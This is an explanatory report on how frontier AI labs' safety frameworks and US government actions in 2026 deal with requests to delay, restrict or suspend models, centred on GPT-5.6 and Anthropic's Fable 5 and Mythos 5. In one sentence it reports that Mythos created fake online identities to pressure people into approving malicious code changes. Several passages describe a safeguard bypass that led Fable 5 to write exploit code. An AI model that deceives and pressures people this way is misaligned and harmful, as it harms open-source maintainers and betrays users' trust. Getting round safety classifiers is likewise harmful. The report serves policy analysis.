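# How AI Labs' Safety Frameworks Handle Government Requests to Delay or Pause a Model

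## Safety frameworks, staged releases and the agencies that review models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs. A company that follows its framework may decide on its own to hold a model back, and a government may also want a model held back. A halt request is any government request or order to delay, limit, suspend or withdraw a model, whether it is an informal question or a binding legal act.

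### A single if-then commitment

Most frameworks make conditional promises. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguard Y is in place. For example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting that advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, closely enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy.

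People who disagree about how near the danger is can accept the same promise, since it requires little beyond testing if the capability never arrives. But it is hard to tell whether a model has the capability. An ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use stand-ins, such as biology questions or harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps. A model that fails an easy stand-in is probably far from the threshold, but passing doesn't establish that a model has crossed it.

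Anthropic (2026) described being in this "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A government reviewer could look at the same results and want more, or something different. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises this possibility for cyber testing, where agency staff and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is and how to fix it.

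Company leaders decide whether to deploy a model under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and neither framework gives government officials a vote. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to deploy the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that appoints part of the board. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation, company leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee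 oversees the decision.

### Origins, 2023 to 2024

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed policies of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Among the three big developers, Anthropic had the earliest framework, the first version of which it dates to 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed with a beta version of its own on 18 December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with a framework that *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented as exploratory. Four days later, sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Under the commitments, the companies'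 home governments could contribute evaluations, advise on thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish. None of the eight numbered paragraphs dealt with a government that wanted a release stopped.

The frameworks have changed a good deal since. Anthropic was on its ninth version by July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August OpenAI called its December 2023 text obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks, but the developers still largely decide what goes in them.

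### Where a model can be held back

A model usually reaches the public in steps, and a halt has a different effect at each.

Employees may use a new model for coding and research months before outsiders see it, and that use carries risks, including theft of the weights and sabotage by the model. OpenAI's framework therefore covers significant AI agents that the company deploys only internally. At the highest capability level, "Critical", the 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This requirement nearly applied in August 2026, when, according to Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not released. eWeek reported that the company had also paused its largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and had given no date for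 resuming it. A halt at this stage interrupts research, and few people outside the company would notice it unless the company disclosed it.

The lab may next do a staged release, giving a small set of trusted partners a preview of the model before general availability. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A preview can give defenders time to repair their systems, but it can also outlast the emergency that prompted it. In October 2026 Anthropic turned its arrangements for security professionals into a programme with three tiers of access, so some restrictions on who may use a capability are now an ongoing part of the product.

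General release makes the model available to anyone who signs up or pays, usually with safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A government that intervenes before general release is asking for a delay, while one that intervenes afterwards is asking for a suspension, the temporary removal of a model already in use. The distinction is not always clear, because one underlying model can be at two stages at once. The Brennan Center, for example, describes Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. An official who wants a model stopped therefore has to specify which version, and for which users.

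Some developers go further and publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Under OpenAI's framework, this can make an earlier safety assessment out of date. OpenAI's testers are supposed to consider what outsiders could do by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on material of their choice.

### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore refuse requests, tighten a filter, close an account or switch the whole service off. A suspension may have to reach several companies, though. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview to its partners through its own interface and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Switching a model off also leaves its past output in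 circulation, including any working attack code it has written. Customers who have built the model into their products, or who use it to find and repair flaws, lose access too.

None of these controls works once a model's weights are published, because each download is a complete copy with no connection to the developer. Anyone who holds the weights can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. A government could order the developer to take down the download page, but that would only slow the spread and leave existing copies working, so a halt can be fully effective only before publication.

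A developer also cannot recall a hosted model from anyone who has stolen its weights, which is why the Carnegie example pairs a rule about release with a rule about storage.

### The agencies

In the United States, the Commerce Department has two separate roles. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, and in June 2026 it used them against two Anthropic models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models and can inform a halt request without issuing one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency responsible for measurement and technical standards, had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

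By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its standing was uncertain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both outlets carried the same Associated Press story, so they count as one report. If the story is right, a company that receives a halt request based on the centre's tests has reason to ask whose judgment the request reflects.

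The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and has a large cybersecurity arm, gained its role through Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the NSA's director decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of advanced cyber capability. The director must consult others, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary. The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing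 AI models remains hidden*.

The Brennan Center points out that the order gives Commerce only a consultative role in developing the classified tests. Yet Commerce issued a binding restriction in June, before the testing process could have been running. The officials best placed to measure a model's cyber capability and those with the legal power to restrict it may therefore work in different departments and rely on different evidence.

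The UK AI Security Institute, a government body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models by agreement with their developers. Four major developers promised at the 2023 Bletchley summit to give access before deployment, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute has since reported findings that officials elsewhere can use, including that Anthropic's Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

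In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and a lab's safety framework has a legal function as well as a voluntary one. OpenAI's governance framework serves as the public summary of its safety measures under the EU's code of practice. It names OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the responsible provider and commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A regulator can hold a company to such commitments, while the NSA has no comparable power when its review is voluntary.

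### Mythos and the turn towards controlling releases

Until spring 2026, much of the debate over frontier risk concerned capabilities that models might acquire later. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its decision not to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. Mythos Preview also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of the searching, and much of the work of turning flaws into attacks,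 without human guidance.

The same ability can be used to repair software or break into it, so it matters a great deal who gets access first. Anthropic feared that the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, Nolan (2026) reported. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company briefed US and UK officials around the announcement. *Anthropic’s New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms* (Mozur and Satariano, 2026) links emergency responses by central banks and intelligence agencies to a second worry, that a private company was deciding who could use the model. Anthropic chose to be cautious, but nothing obliged the next developer to do the same, and Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less interested in safety.

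Officials had come to see the release decision itself as a matter of national security. The Brennan Center lists Mythos among the motives for the June executive order. Within two weeks of that order, the US government had invited developers to submit models for review and directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither the company frameworks nor the Seoul commitments had settled who may ask for a halt, on what grounds and for how long, how the request could be appealed, or what would be disclosed about it.

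## Requests to delay a release, and when they amount to orders

Officials can simply ask a developer to postpone a release. The developer may agree because the reasons are good, because it fears what would follow a refusal, because it had already promised to wait, or because the law requires it to. Outsiders often can't tell which, since in every case the model comes out late and the company talks about cooperation. But the reason affects who is responsible for the delay and what the developer can do about it.

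### Four cases

Three questions separate the cases: what authority the officials rely on, what happens if the developer refuses, and who can end the restriction.

| Case | Source of authority | Consequence of refusal | Who can end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free request | None | None | The developer, at any time |
| Informal coercion (a request backed by an implied threat) | None for the delay itself, but officials hold some other power over the company | Probable use of that other power | The developer on paper, officials in practice |
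| Advance commitment | The developer's earlier consent | Breach of a promise, with whatever penalty the terms carry | Whoever the terms name, or a fixed end date |
| Legal order | A statute or regulation | Civil or criminal penalties | The issuing agency, a court or the legislature |

The line between a free request and informal coercion is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what the developer can reasonably expect to happen if it refuses, as well as on the wording. An official may sincerely be asking a favour while the developer has good reason to think it will lose an export licence or a federal contract if it refuses. It helps to know how officials treated the last company that displeased them, and whether a developer that has agreed to wait would end the delay without the government's approval.

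Whether an advance commitment obliges a developer to delay a release depends on what the developer promised. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before deployment, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Agreeing to an evaluation does not in itself commit them to wait for a good result. In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these requires a signatory to delay a release when officials ask.

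### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The White House set out a general review procedure in section 3 of the executive order of 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a test for models and a framework for reviewing them.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop the classified cyber benchmarks and set the threshold that the NSA's director applies when designating a model as covered. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning which results put it above the threshold.

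Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework. Under (b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. Under (b)(ii), it can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Under (b)(iii), the developer and the government jointly select the "trusted partners" who get early access.

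The 30 days were a compromise between the 90 allowed in a leaked draft and the 14 the companies had wanted, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. The period ends when the model is released to "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release and is earlier than much of the press coverage suggested. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the early-access stage can last. Under the order, a model could therefore spend 30 days with the government and then an indefinite period with trusted partners. However, the clause counts back from the developer's planned release date, and it gives officials no power to extend the period or to refuse permission at the end.

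Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but adds that the same section builds the benchmark a mandatory system would need. The clause stops anyone from reading a licensing power into section 3, but it doesn't remove agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

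Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or treated the review as compulsory, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. It would have to sue under some other law that they had broken.

In the table's terms, the order invites developers to make an advance commitment. A developer that accepts agrees to a review of limited length, and one that declines has turned down a request it was formally free to refuse.

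### The framework finalised in August

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who saw it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the White House announced on 3 August that the text was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the final text with companies at the White House.

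Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which drew on people briefed on that meeting, gives the fullest account of the framework. The framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. This goes beyond the executive order's threshold, which concerns only cyber capabilities. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which lets them test something like the real product but also means they will find any problems shortly before launch, when a delay is most disruptive.

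The framework excludes open models, those with published weights, and disclaims any restriction on them after release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies they were considering extending it to these models. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because review before release matters most for open models. It makes more sense as a limit on what a voluntary scheme can reach. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. American developers that want the government's goodwill have something to lose by refusing its requests.

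A month later, companies were still unsure how the process worked. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a separate story about incident reporting, listed questions that industry sources considered unanswered: how to engage the government, who has access to the models or reviews them, and how to define a covered model. OpenAI had released Astra by then. The reported terms also don't specify what happens if reviewers find a serious flaw on the 29th day.

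The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. For later launches such as GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, the public therefore depends on what developers and officials choose to disclose about whether there was a review, how long it lasted and whether it changed anything.

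### GPT-5.6, June to July 2026

The best-documented request came before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might need to stagger the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, but it did not expect a limit of about 20 customers, each subject to government approval.

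Two White House offices made the request: the Office of the National Cyber Director and the office that advises the president on science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. On 24 June, Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted all the relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* gives a stronger account, also from unnamed sources, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model without approval.

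In a memo to staff on 25 June, reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the limited preview. OpenAI's public wording was milder. When the preview opened on 26 June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed because it thought this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

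OpenAI's own framework did not require such a tight limit. The company rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical". In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most powerful version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. However, OpenAI cited its uncertainty about such tests as one reason for a phased release, so the caution came partly from the company itself.

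CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI announced the launch late that night and made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the release, reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but the public can't tell how much of this improvement came from the talks.

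A White House official disputed that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release.

The officials cited no legal authority for the restriction, and section 3 gave them none. OpenAI could in theory have ended the preview at any time, but in practice officials approved each customer, and the company announced a date only after its talks with the government had ended well.

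The consequence of refusing is harder to establish because nobody has published an explicit threat. But on 12 June, two weeks before the preview, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models or face licensing restrictions. According to a source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, Anthropic had already completed testing with the government and received approval to deploy one of them. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that launching against officials' wishes would bring a similar ultimatum.

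The episode therefore fits informal coercion better than a free request, at least in its effect. There is some evidence against this reading. OpenAI was working with officials on the release before they acted against Anthropic, and it said the government supported its plan for a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. The conclusion would change if a record showed that OpenAI had told officials it might launch anyway and that they had accepted this.

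### When pressure becomes unlawful

American courts have dealt with informal coercion mainly as a threat to free speech. The leading case is Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young readers, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court held that the arrangement was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban a book. It rejected the state's argument that distributors were free to ignore the advice, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard thinly veiled threats of prosecution.

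In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its advocacy for gun rights. According to the complaint, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their legal violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not threaten government action against a speaker, or a company the speaker relies on, to punish or suppress speech.

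A developer bringing such a claim would have to show that a reasonable person, knowing the context, would take the officials' words as a threat of adverse action. Lower courts look at the wording and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the recipient felt threatened, and any mention of consequences. No single factor is decisive, and a threat can be implicit. The developer would also have to show that the threat was aimed at its speech and that the developer would have released the model without the threat.

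The evidence is mixed on whether the government coerced OpenAI into a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Lutnick's department held a power that it had just used against a competitor, which would greatly help OpenAI argue that it was coerced. So would a post by Altman about the preview. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes him calling it "bad news" and saying that the company had been planning an open launch. But Altman later described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth", and OpenAI had given its own reasons for a phased release. Government lawyers would quote both, and a company that publicly thanks officials for their cooperation also gives them evidence that it was not coerced.

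A more basic difficulty is that releasing a model may not count as speech. Some precedent favours developers. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software because programmers use code to communicate ideas. Model weights are a harder case because they are long lists of numbers that nobody reads to learn what someone thinks, and access to a hosted model looks more like a service than a publication. A model's answers look more like speech, but in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

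Even if a court treated the release as speech, it might conclude that officials were concerned with what the model could do to computer systems, not with the ideas it expressed. Another appeals court took this approach in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), when it upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The code was partly expressive, but the injunction targeted what the program did. A developer would have a much stronger case if officials made approval depend on how a model answered political questions. The Center for American Progress fears that this could happen in secret.

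If the speech argument fails, the developer has to argue that officials acted without authority from Congress. Just Security predicts that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. An informal request is much harder to challenge, because the government can reply that it made no decision for a court to overturn.

### The argument over complying

Since a court case would be slow and uncertain, a developer that receives a request mostly has to decide for itself. The argument for complying runs as follows:

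1. Officials may have evidence about the danger that they cannot share.
2. A short delay is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent.
3. A refusal invites something worse, such as a formal order.
4. So a developer should agree to a short delay when officials ask for one.

The first premise is plausible. The government's cyber benchmarks are classified, and intelligence agencies may know which attackers are waiting for a new model or which systems they could break into with it. But officials might have secret evidence behind any request, so a developer can't use the premise to tell a good request from a bad one. The action against Anthropic is a reason for some doubt. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model Fable and found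 no risks that other public models didn't already pose. Stamos may not have seen any classified material, so his review doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that knowledgeable outsiders can find the official reason unconvincing.

The second premise held up fairly well for GPT-5.6, which was delayed 13 days. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* noted that the delay even had an advantage for OpenAI, because the company is harder to blame if something goes wrong with a model that the government helped to release. But a developer can't know in advance that a delay will be short. Altman hoped for a couple of weeks when the preview began, and nothing in the executive order would have held officials to that. Defenders also lose time with a model that OpenAI considers better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. Tom's Hardware reported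 that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argues that unexplained interventions will make companies slow down new models in general.

The third premise is the strongest as a matter of prudence, given what had just happened to Anthropic, but it is a strange reason for voluntary cooperation. A developer that complies because it fears an order is not responding to a request it can freely refuse, so relying mainly on this premise means conceding the critics' main point.

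They reply that compliance creates a licensing system without a law behind it. A licensing system exists when a company needs official permission to act, and developers need that permission in practice if they always wait for approval when officials ask them to. Developers then bear the burdens of a licence without the usual protections, because Congress has passed no statute that sets standards for this permission, a deadline for deciding or a right to have a court review the decision.

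The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer and made the later framework "voluntary" in name only. It also worries about favouritism. An administration could, it suggests, give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. These abuses are hypothetical, but no published rule would prevent them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute was also critical, telling Semafor in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

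Just Security gives another reason not to treat the companies' agreement as a sign that the arrangement is fair. Large developers may like a system based on private dealings with the White House, because they have the access to influence it and smaller competitors don't. A leading lab could therefore comply willingly even if the arrangement places a burden on others.

The administration denies that developers need permission to release a model. It says that testing and meetings are voluntary, that companies choose their release dates, and that the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials had a real security concern about a model with capabilities like those of Mythos, and they had to deal with it before the framework was ready. The administration's account has some support, since the restriction ended within two weeks and Altman said the government seemed to share the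 goal of a quick and fair process. Outside the administration, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also favours a voluntary system, in which labs would give CAISI a few weeks before release to examine models with materially new capabilities. This would need no new legislation. But the institute also warns that a regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. They still disagree about whether developers are free to refuse such requests until then. The White House's assurance would be easier to believe if a developer had refused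 a request like the one OpenAI received, released its model on schedule and faced no consequences.

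## Legal powers to stop a model, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6, US officials asked Anthropic to take down a model. Later that day, the Commerce Department issued a binding order covering two models. The department used export law, which controls what leaves the country, but the order ended up cutting off every American user as well. Few governments have a legal power designed for stopping a model, so whether they can stop one depends largely on how broadly their older powers apply.

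### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

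On Friday 12 June officials telephoned Anthropic, and the two sides describe the calls differently. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an administration official who said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree on whether officials could reach the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Without a public record of the calls, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic turned down a request or had too little time to answer it.

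The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

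Restricting access by nationality was difficult. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for a hosted model with an email address, that anyone can disguise their location with a commercial virtual private network, and that a location filter would not block a foreign-born engineer in the San Francisco office. The order also did not stop an American from asking the model a question and sending the answer abroad.

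On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the text of the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

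By these dates, the controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was offline for 19. Published accounts vary by a day because they measure different things. For example, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the models were offline for 18 days, but that is the time from the order to its withdrawal. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown to the day after the order, although Anthropic announced it on the Friday night.

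### What Anthropic changed, and what the government tested

Anthropic's main fix was a new safety classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

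Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The government's own explanation was much less detailed. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but that phrase does not specify what had changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

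Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), set aside computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But most of it had little to do with the flaw that Amazon found, and a company whose newest product is offline is in a poor position to refuse extra terms. In his second letter, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate.

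In a public statement on 30 June, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But about a week later, when OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a White House official denied that the government grants any such permission.

### The dispute over the bypass

Officials gave more than one reason for the order, but the public case was mostly about the bypass. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5 users the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

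Semafor reported a further concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this concern with it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*.

Each of these reasons implies a different condition for ending the restriction. A better classifier would address a worry about the bypass, but it wouldn't help if government networks still needed repair. If the worry was about a foreign partner, Anthropic would have to change its customer list. Anthropic couldn't tell from the letter which of these concerns it had to address.

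Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It argued that if officials recalled a model over every narrow bypass, no frontier developer could release any model.

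Some outside specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the findings and called them defensive work (Ma, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories considered models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (SC Media, *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*).

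This argument is incomplete because weaker models may match Fable 5 on the simple vulnerabilities in one report and still fall far behind on harder targets, which an official would care about most. The comparison shows that the demonstrated outputs were ordinary, but it can't by itself show that the same technique would have produced only ordinary outputs elsewhere. Another limitation is that Anthropic ran the comparison and gave Moussouris her copy of the findings.

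Even so, the dispute's outcome fits Anthropic's account better. If the bypass had given the public Mythos's full abilities, a classifier aimed at one technique would have been a weak reason to restore worldwide access to the model 18 days later. Officials may have had other reasons by then, such as repairs to government systems, but they have not stated any.

### How an is-informed letter works

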